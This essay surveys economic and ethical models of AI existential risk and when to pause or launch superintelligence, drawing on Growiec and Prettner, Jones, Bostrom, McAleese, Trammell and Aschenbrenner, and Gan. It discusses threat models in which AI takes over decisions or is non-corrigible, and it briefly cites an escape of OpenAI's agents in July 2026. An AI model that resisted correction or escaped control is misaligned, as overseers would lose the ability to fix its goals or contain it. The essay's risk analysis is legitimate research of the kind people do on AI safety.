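Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the danger into a chain of events. AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁, and it takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. With probability p₃, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If they don't, there is still a probability p₄ that the AI is "non-corrigible", meaning that nobody can correct its goals when they later turn out to be wrong. The total probability of doom is

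p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. Doom can take several forms. The AI might not value human survival at all, or it might pursue a measure of welfare that omits something people need, such as fresh water. It could overlook the mounting side effects of rapid growth, or stop working once people can't live without it. In the good outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", an AI with the right goals runs an economy that grows by perhaps 20 to 30 per cent a year.

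They compare this gamble with growth of 1.75 per cent a year under human control. Their baseline assumes 30 per cent growth with AI, a 3 per cent discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, broadly in line with studies of how people behave. The planner's choice depends on the form of the danger.

| Form of the danger | When the planner accepts the technology |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction at a later date | If it comes at least 196 years after the AI takes over |
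| One-off risk when the AI takes over | If the risk is below 0.28% |
| Delayed extinction after 50 years, plus a 0.003% immediate risk | If the chance of the delayed extinction is below 1.2% |
| Continuing hazard that rises with the logarithm of consumption | Never |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion, the planner would probably avoid the technology unless it was almost completely safe. However, the 0.28 per cent figure also depends on a very high value of life. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, whereas Jones fits it to the value that Americans appear to place on their lives. Their cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if a person could survive on a dollar a year. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

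Using Jones's figure in the otherwise unchanged baseline raises the acceptable one-off risk from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent would therefore reject the technology under the original calculation but accept it under the revised one. Realistic risk aversion makes the planner much more cautious than logarithmic utility would, but it doesn't imply that AI must be almost completely safe.

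Even 16 per cent may be too high, because the calculation assumes that rapid growth is possible only if AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner argue that slow human decisions would otherwise limit growth. If AI could raise growth substantially while people stayed in charge, the planner would have less reason to take the risk.

Their estimates of what safety is worth depend less on the value of life. With logarithmic utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 per cent. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year makes up an 80 per cent loss in a little over five years, so the planner would also accept a delay of at least five years if it removed all of that risk.

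### Risks that continue or recur

A one-off risk is a poor description of AI if each new generation of models brings a new danger. A planner who accepts a 30 per cent risk of extinction three times has a 34 per cent chance of surviving. As harsimony points out, a society that keeps taking such risks will eventually be ruined, so the risk it accepts has to fall over time. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have modelled how a richer society might lower its risk by spending more on safety.

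The dangers of AI may also arrive before most of its benefits. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of "weak links", the tasks that slow down everything else. But a single powerful ability can be dangerous much sooner, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system. If so, a pause in the next few years would sacrifice less growth than these models imply, because the largest gains would still be some way off.

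### When waiting lowers the risk

None of these models includes a pause. In Jones's simple model, growth and danger both depend only on how long the AI runs, so starting later gains nothing. In the fuller model, the planner can only adopt AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until nobody can make it any safer, and only then compare the remaining risk with the cutoff. So a risk below the cutoff does not by itself justify going ahead immediately.

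Adding a one-year delay to the fuller model shows how much safety research would have to reduce the risk to justify waiting. Suppose that γ is 2, that AI brings 10 per cent growth but does not lengthen lives, and that the risk is 4 per cent. This is below the cutoff of 4.9 per cent, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. But waiting a year is better still if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.12 percentage points. If AI would also double lifespans, the reduction has to be nearly 0.6 points, because the delay also postpones the lower death rate. Both figures are fairly small compared with a 4 per cent risk, but they assume that the year's work is done only once and that no rival goes ahead in the meantime.

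### Whose preferences count

The planner has a single attitude to risk, but real people differ. *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (Gilson, 2024) reports Jones's concern that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and chief executives to make the decision, and likewise suspect that these people have an unusually low aversion to existential risk. Competition may push them to take the gamble even if they would rather not.

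Poorer people may also have more reason to accept the risk of extinction from AI, because extra income is worth more to them. In Jones's simple model with γ at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their annual consumption. That person would run an AI with a 2 per cent annual risk of extinction for about five years, whereas the average American would not run it at all.

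This assumes that everyone shares in the growth. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that could lose income to AI and can't buy shares in the private companies that would profit from it. If these households are sufficiently risk-averse, they choose to block AI development even when blocking it is costly and the winners would gain enough to compensate them. Their choice depends on whether anyone actually pays that compensation. Giving households a stake in AI companies could therefore reduce their support for a halt without making the technology any safer.

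Jones's planner also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and Jones notes that accounting for this could lower the cutoffs.

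## Delay counted in the lives of people now alive

Jones's calculations suggest that people should accept far more risk for longer lives than for higher incomes. Bostrom takes this idea further in his February 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He leaves income aside and calculates which launch date would give people now alive the most years of good life.

### The surgery comparison

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and building superintelligence to a risky operation the patient is considering. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient's small daily risk of death keeps adding up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but success would bring many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for too long.

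In this comparison, the disease is ordinary mortality, which accounts for about 62 million deaths a year. Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence with the right goals could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so each year of delay would lead to more deaths.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves out future generations and what Bostrom calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He claims only that this view may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, not that it is the correct one. He also says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody can simply choose a launch date.

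### The choice between now and never

The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Bostrom assumes that without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

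If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent.

The threshold is this high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent, which is still higher than most estimates of the danger discussed earlier.

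### How long to wait for safer AI

People could also launch superintelligence later, after researchers have made it safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105. Until the launch, everyone faces a yearly hazard of death, m₀, of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent. A successful launch lowers it to m₁, which is 1/1,400. A person's expected remaining years are then

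(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest when

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is negative, launching immediately is best. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent.

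The best wait is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With the same initial risk of 50 per cent, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. The best wait is 3.9 years if the risk falls by 50 per cent a year, and just under a year if it falls by 99 per cent, because most of the risk is soon gone.

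### When another year stops paying

A simpler model from 2021, which Bostrom attributes to Binder, helps explain why it can be best to stop waiting while the risk is still substantial. In that model, the goal is to maximize the chance that humanity survives until a successful launch. Waiting pays as long as it raises the chance of success by a greater proportion each year than the background hazard, m, which is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first. The two are equal when the risk from AI has fallen to

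m/(m + r)

Suppose that the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year and that AI risk again falls by 10 per cent a year. Humanity should then wait until AI risk is just under 1 per cent, which takes about 38 years if it starts at 50 per cent. If the risk of waiting is instead an individual's 2.5 per cent annual chance of death, the wait should end when AI risk reaches about 19 per cent, which takes only nine years. The second wait is much shorter because any given person is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is to die out.

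However, the 2.5 per cent figure is too high for a short delay. It assumes that a child and a 90-year-old are equally likely to die next year. In a world of about 8.2 billion people, it would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual 62 million, which is about 0.75 per cent of the population.

This greatly affects the best launch date. If the hazard stayed at 0.75 per cent, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula would be when the risk from AI had fallen to 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. With an initial risk of 20 per cent, that would mean waiting about 11 years, not eight months. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. The 97 per cent threshold stays the same, since it depends only on total life expectancy.

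### Discounting, quality of life and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds several refinements. The table shows the best wait when the risk falls by 10 per cent a year. Each row also includes the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress alone | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
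| Future years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a later launch because most of the 1,400 years are far away, whereas the danger of dying at launch is close.

A better quality of life after the launch favours launching earlier, since each year of delay is another year of worse life. But if life after the launch is ten times as good, the best wait with a 50 per cent initial risk is still 4.1 years. Even if it were infinitely good, people should wait about three and a half years to improve their chances of living to enjoy it.

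An improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after the launch is no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is twice as good, the same increase shortens the best wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

The last row assumes that ten extra years are worth more to someone who would otherwise live for 30 years than to someone who would live for 1,390. People who value years this way are more reluctant to gamble the years they already have, so they prefer to wait longer. Bostrom sets the curvature, which measures this reluctance, at 0.26, a typical value from studies in health economics. Someone with that curvature is still fairly tolerant of risk, and would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a 60 per cent chance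 of doubling the value of their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse, and they would want a later launch than the table gives.

For someone who accepts AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5 per cent, none of these refinements justifies a delay unless the risk falls by more than 10 per cent a year. If it falls by 50 per cent a year, the best delay with all the refinements is 4.4 months.

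### Priority to the worse off

The best launch date also varies from person to person. In the simple model, with a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch in about four months, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or unhappy have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch.

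Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Giving priority to old and sick people favours an earlier date because they have less time to wait. Giving priority to the poor does too, because people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger on average.

The opposite conclusion follows if a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then have the strongest claim to protection from a dangerous launch. Bostrom thinks this view rests on confusing age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study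 is good evidence that old people value their remaining months, but it can't show how they would value another thousand years.

### Fast progress, then a short pause

The simpler model assumes that safety improves at a constant rate. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have a superintelligence that they could deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before they deploy it. In Phase 2, researchers can for the first time study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety improves rapidly at the start of Phase 2, then gradually slows as researchers solve the easier problems.

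The table shows one of his scenarios, with the risk calculated for a system that starts Phase 2 at 50 per cent.

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Long-term research | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

The best pause is 1.3 years, which is when the fast progress ends. The first 1.3 years remove 24 percentage points of risk, while the next five years would remove only six. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, the best pause is 3.6 months, and with 80 per cent it is 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods does, so the estimated lengths are only as reliable as the guesses about how long each period lasts.

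This model can also favour speeding up Phase 1 and then pausing in Phase 2, a strategy Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year of delay leads to about the same number of deaths in either phase, but it reduces the risk from AI much more in Phase 2. Suppose that Phase 1 would normally last five years, with risk falling by 5 per cent a year. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and developers could skip Phase 1 entirely, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than if they had taken the full five years without pausing.

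Following only the first half of this advice would be dangerous. A developer who skipped Phase 1 and then could not pause, perhaps because of a rival, would launch at a 50 per cent risk. Taking the full five years would have lowered the risk to about 39 per cent, even without a pause. The model also assumes that a system can't cause a catastrophe while researchers are studying it. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that this is far from guaranteed.

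Bostrom considers the possibility that the world becomes more dangerous before the launch, for example because weaker AI helps people make biological weapons. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 20 per cent, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

If developers do not know how dangerous their system is, it is better to let the launch date depend on test results. Bostrom models a series of imperfect tests in which a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe fails only 20 per cent of the time. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by about two years and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both cases, but only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

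### Who decides, and who benefits

Nobody can opt out of the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse an operation. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before a launch, but would not require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit similarly objected that a utilitarian planner, not the patient, seems to decide whether to operate.

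Bostrom replied that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He added that one can study the consequences of a choice without taking a position on who should make it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Haggstrom's point, because people who want launch dates more than a decade apart would all get the same date.

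Averages can also hide unequal gains. If a successful launch gave half of humanity 1,400 years but left the other half with 40, average life expectancy would be 720 years, and the now-or-never threshold would fall only slightly, from 97 to 94 per cent. Yet half of humanity would be risking death for no gain in lifespan. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might benefit more than others, but leaves this question out of the paper.

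### What people want besides more years

People often care about more than how long and how well they live. Kulveit's examples include wanting their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world better. He agreed that people may want humanity to continue, but said this belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not carried out.

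Leaving out future generations makes a large difference. Another commenter recalculated the simple model for people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy to protect future generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, but the risk at launch drops from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. On these figures, even someone who cares only moderately about the future of humanity would prefer a much longer delay.

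Some commenters doubted that most people care even that much, citing falling birth rates and how little governments spend on the distant future. But this evidence shows at most that people put themselves and their families first, and such people could still be willing to give up a tenth of a very long life. Haggstrom suspects that the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, the model's basic assumption about what people want is wrong.

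The model also treats every catastrophe as immediate death for everyone. Some commenters worried about worse outcomes, such as a small group using AI to enslave everyone else. Including these outcomes would favour more caution. But Bostrom notes that an AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

### Other ways to live longer

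The case for an early launch is much weaker if medicine can greatly extend lives without superintelligence. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. They might then choose to wait 50 years for safer AI, since fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at current death rates.

He also models a fall in the death rate to 1/1,400 a year at the start of Phase 2. In the scenario from the table with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the lower death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. The best pause becomes 14.9 years if people discount the future at 1.5 per cent instead of 3.

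One forum critic complained that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. He suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he saw as another reason to pause as late as possible. The objection still seems right, because the main results assume that death rates do not change before the launch. Even a moderate chance of a breakthrough would therefore be a reason to wait longer.

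Freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later could also reduce the harm of delay. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but very few people use them.

### Misuse of the 97 per cent figure

Haggstrom fears that politicians or AI executives will treat the paper as a guide to policy. He describes its restriction to existing people as "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation as merely the result of a calculation. Kulveit expected people to quote the paper loosely in support of going faster. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible and said he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

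Another critic argued that the 97 per cent threshold is strange, citing a footnote in which Bostrom writes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the critic said, the simple model would approve of killing almost 97 per cent of people for certain, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises and leaves out how the gains and losses are distributed. He also thought that deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to progress.

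The reply is reasonable, but the paper's abstract says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which encourages the looser reading. Critics can also overstate the results. Haggstrom points out that an immediate launch is sometimes optimal in Bostrom's calculations even at a 95 per cent risk. In the basic timing model, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the optimal wait in that model is 15.5 years.

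## Future generations and the other dangers of waiting

An impersonal view, unlike Bostrom's case for an early launch, also counts the good lives that future people could live. If humanity survives, those people could vastly outnumber everyone alive now, so the survival of civilisation matters far more than how soon AI's benefits arrive. This usually favours a much longer wait. But waiting has to reduce the total risk that civilisation is destroyed, whether by AI or by something else.

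### Astronomical waste

The best-known argument of this kind is also Bostrom's. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If advanced computers could run simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

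This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes that safety should come first, because a delay loses only a small part of the future, while a catastrophe loses all of it. Suppose that the future would last L years and that each year is equally valuable. Raising the chance of reaching it by Δp is then worth a delay of at least

Δp × L

Bostrom writes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1 per cent of a billion years is 10 million. By the same reasoning, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by one in a billion.

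People often cite only half of this argument. According to the reference entry *astronomical waste*, writers typically use the phrase to mean the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom meant the cost of expanding late.

The argument assumes that future lives would be worth living, that total value increases with the number of people, and that a life counts equally no matter when it occurs. Bostrom thinks the conclusion holds even if these assumptions are only partly true.

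### What a long pause has to achieve

Supporters of a pause sometimes make the same point with a rough calculation. In one version, superintelligence has a 50 per cent chance of going well if developers build it by 2034, and a 70 per cent chance if they wait until 2100. A good outcome is worth $10^26, about the yearly output of a trillion present-day Earths. The 66-year delay costs 1 per cent of that, and a bad outcome is worth roughly nothing by comparison. The expected values are

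launch by 2034: 0.5 × 10^26 = 5 × 10^25

launch in 2100: 0.7 × 0.99 × 10^26 = 6.9 × 10^25

The pause would still be the better choice if it improved the odds by far less than 20 points. Since the delay loses only 1 per cent of the value, the chance of a good outcome has to rise only from 50 to about 50.5 per cent. The result depends much more on the assumption that 66 years are a tiny part of what is at stake. That assumption fails for someone who cares only about people now alive, most of whom would be dead by 2100.

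The calculation also leaves out the chance that something else destroys civilisation before 2100. For the early launch to be better, that chance would have to exceed 28 per cent if waiting really adds 20 points, but only about 1 per cent if it adds one point.

### Dangers that continue while AI waits

In McAleese's year-by-year comparison, delaying superintelligence by a year lowers total existential risk if the extra safety research reduces the risk from AI by more than all other risks add in that year. McAleese guesses that launching superintelligence in 2022 would have carried a 50 per cent risk and that removing this risk would take about 50 years, a reduction of one percentage point a year.

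For the other risks, McAleese uses estimates from *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The yearly figures below spread each risk evenly over a century.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Natural events, such as asteroid strikes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
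| Climate change and other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 each | 0.002% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Other human-made dangers, foreseen and unforeseen | 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 | 0.05% |

The risks in the first four rows add up to about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times less than the one percentage point that safety research removes. McAleese calculates that if these were the only other dangers, AI could be delayed for a thousand years without much added risk.

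The main worry is new technologies, whose risks (the last two rows) add up to about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. McAleese therefore thinks it might be safer to build AI first, so that it can help humanity survive the other risks. But comparing the totals is misleading, because the condition depends on how much each risk changes in a year. Eight per cent over a century is about 0.08 per cent a year, less than a tenth of the reduction in risk that a year of safety research is supposed to achieve.

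Delay would raise total risk if most of the danger from new technologies came in the next few years, or if safety research achieved much less than McAleese assumes. Either could be true. Ord published his estimates in 2020, before AI could do much to help someone design a pathogen. A pause would also delay the more advanced AI that Bostrom thinks could help counter new bioweapons.

A more dangerous world would shorten the best wait. In the simple model from the previous section in which only humanity's survival matters, raising the background risk from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year shortens the best wait from 38 years to about 17 if the initial AI risk is 50 per cent. If the initial AI risk is 5 per cent, the same change shortens the best wait from 16 years to zero.

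Governments could also try to slow all dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, an approach called differential technological development. This could delay AI while leaving people less exposed to engineered pandemics than a pause on AI alone would. McAleese doubts that countries could easily coordinate this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of differential development could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

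### The argument that faster growth is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, challenge the idea that slowing down is the cautious choice. In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Cumulative risk is then the sum, over every level of technology, of

hazard rate at that level × time spent at that level

Suppose that humanity must face a catastrophe hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for 50 years, then 0.5 per cent a year for another 50, before it reaches safety. The cumulative hazard is 0.3, which means a 26 per cent chance of catastrophe. If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level, and the chance falls to 14 per cent. Stopping permanently at the first level would keep the hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, but catastrophe would eventually be certain because the hazard would never end.

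If no level of technology is ever safe, catastrophe is also certain, however fast technology advances. So in this model, faster progress either improves the odds of long-run survival or has no effect on them.

Their second argument is that the future might be safer because people will be richer. As in Jones's models, richer people value staying alive more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk rises with new technology and then falls as spending on safety catches up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the curvature of utility, γ, is above 1.

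They illustrate this with an example in which γ is 1.5 and the hazard, now 0.1 per cent a year, peaks in about 25 years. In this example, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise it by 0.7 percentage points.

On these numbers, a short pause would add little risk. Freezing all technology for one year would add one more year at a hazard of 0.1 per cent, which lowers the chance of survival by about 0.065 percentage points. The pause would be worthwhile if a year of AI safety research raised the chance of survival by slightly more than that. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier draft that "even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail the future of humanity", but the later simulation doesn't support such a strong claim about a pause of a year or two.

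### Why the argument may fail for AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is about speeding up all technology together, whereas a pause on frontier AI would let other work, such as vaccine research, continue. They accept that slowing particular technologies can reduce risk, and say their paper is not an argument against regulating the use of dangerous ones. However, AI increasingly helps with research in every other field, so a long pause might slow technology more broadly than a halt to a single field would, such as one branch of biology.

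The result can reverse if safety doesn't speed up along with everything else. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous in proportion to (1 + t)^k after t years, while protective measures improve on a fixed timetable and divide the danger by (1 + t)². Humanity can survive if k is below 1, but catastrophe becomes certain if faster progress pushes k above 1. AI resembles this example if safety research needs calendar time and faster AI development doesn't speed it up.

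Going faster also doesn't reduce step hazard if each new model carries a fixed amount of it. If running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other, going faster increases the total hazard unless society responds with enough extra safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can make faster growth safer even in that case. But this depends partly on one safety measure protecting against several experiments at once, as monitoring sewage for new diseases does, unlike protective equipment, which has to be bought for every laboratory.

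Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) have since revised the paper and now conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an issue of a business newsletter, presents this as a case against slowing down. But a positive rate can be lower than the current one, and the newsletter quotes a passage acknowledging that faster growth can increase the danger from developing new technology.

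Finally, the wealth effect reduces risk only if richer societies actually buy the extra safety. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's draft, in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. Growiec and Prettner also note that poor coordination could prevent risk from falling, and that an AI might underestimate the danger if its values were fixed before anyone recognised it. This seems the most serious problem in the case of AI, because the wealth effect works over decades, while competing AI companies release stronger models every few months.

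### Later dangers and discounting

The claim that a small cut in risk is worth millions of years of delay also assumes that humanity will be fairly safe afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that assumption in a paper described in Harris's *Summary* (2023). If the danger stays high in every later century, surviving this one is worth much less, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway.

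If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, humanity's expected future would be about 450 years. Cutting today's risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of roughly five years, rather than Bostrom's 10 million. His figure is plausible only if the present danger is temporary. Safe superintelligence might make it temporary by removing most other risks, but it is uncertain whether such a system could do this.

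A lasting risk of extinction has the same effect as a discount rate, since both reduce the weight given to distant years. The table shows how much a one-year pause would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile if the chance of a good outcome is initially 90 per cent. It assumes that a successful launch brings steady benefits so large that life before the launch hardly counts.

| Yearly discount rate | Reduction in risk needed |
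|---|---|
| None, with a billion-year future | About one in a billion |
| 0.1% | 0.09 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 3% | 2.7 percentage points |

Discounting favours an earlier launch here, but it often favoured a later one in Bostrom's calculations for existing people, because those calculations also counted the ordinary years of life that a failed launch would take away. Bostrom notes in the 2003 paper that utilitarians commonly reject discounting future people's welfare merely because it comes later. Discounting for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy it is much less controversial.

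### Whether the long-run future would be good

Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, because people commonly think most lives today are worthwhile, and a civilisation able to settle space could presumably do at least as well. But such a civilisation could create suffering on an enormous scale. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, helping humanity survive would do harm on this view. Extra time could still be valuable if people used it to make the future better, and a pause that made a terrible outcome less likely would be worth more than one that only prevented extinction.

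Some people doubt the assumption that a future without humans would be worthless, because an AI that replaced humanity might have experiences that matter morally. But in the example with a launch in 2034 or 2100, the early launch is better only if the failed outcome is worth at least 95 per cent as much as the good one, and few people would value it that highly.

### A pause that becomes permanent

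On an impersonal view, never building advanced AI could be nearly as bad as extinction, if AI is necessary for most of what humanity could achieve. A small chance that a short pause becomes permanent can therefore cancel its benefit. For example, if a pause would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 91 per cent, a 1.1 per cent chance of it becoming permanent is enough to cancel that gain.

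Bostrom describes one way delay could become endless. Leaders might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if everyone is rational, because the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to postpone the launch for decades. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, so he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad powers. A strict global ban would leave no competitor free to continue development.

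However, future generations can lift a ban but can't undo extinction. Even a thousand-year ban would use up only a millionth of a billion-year future. The greater problem is surviving that long. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. McAleese's figures give a 97 per cent chance without new technologies, but only about 44 per cent if the dangers from new technologies continue at the same rate. At the annual risk implied by either the 37 or the 44 per cent figure, 30 extra years of waiting would add only two or three percentage points of risk.

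## What extra time buys

A pause reduces the danger from AI only if people use the time to make later models safer. How much safer those models become depends on how productive safety research is. Nobody has measured that productivity, but Gan has modeled how high it would have to be for waiting to make sense.

### When another month is worthwhile

Suppose that a company pauses for a month and then carries on exactly as it would have done. According to Gan, the pause lowers the total danger if

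m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained during the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard from existing models while the company waits.

In Gan's scenario, A is 1.386 at the start, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A month of research at the usual rate adds 0.086 to safety knowledge, which removes about 8 per cent of all later hazard. The benefit is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, while the hazard of waiting is 0.00235. A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 per cent. The pause would reduce the danger even if safety research were much less productive, as long as the month's work removed more than about 0.17 per cent of the later hazard.

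Waiting becomes less attractive as models get stronger, because the existing model is more dangerous to keep and there is less future risk for new knowledge to reduce. In the scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed, and waiting another month stops being worthwhile after 15.9 months. That point moves to 16.7 months if the company shifts its capability-research compute to safety during the pause, and to 14.8 months if it uses all its compute to serve customers.

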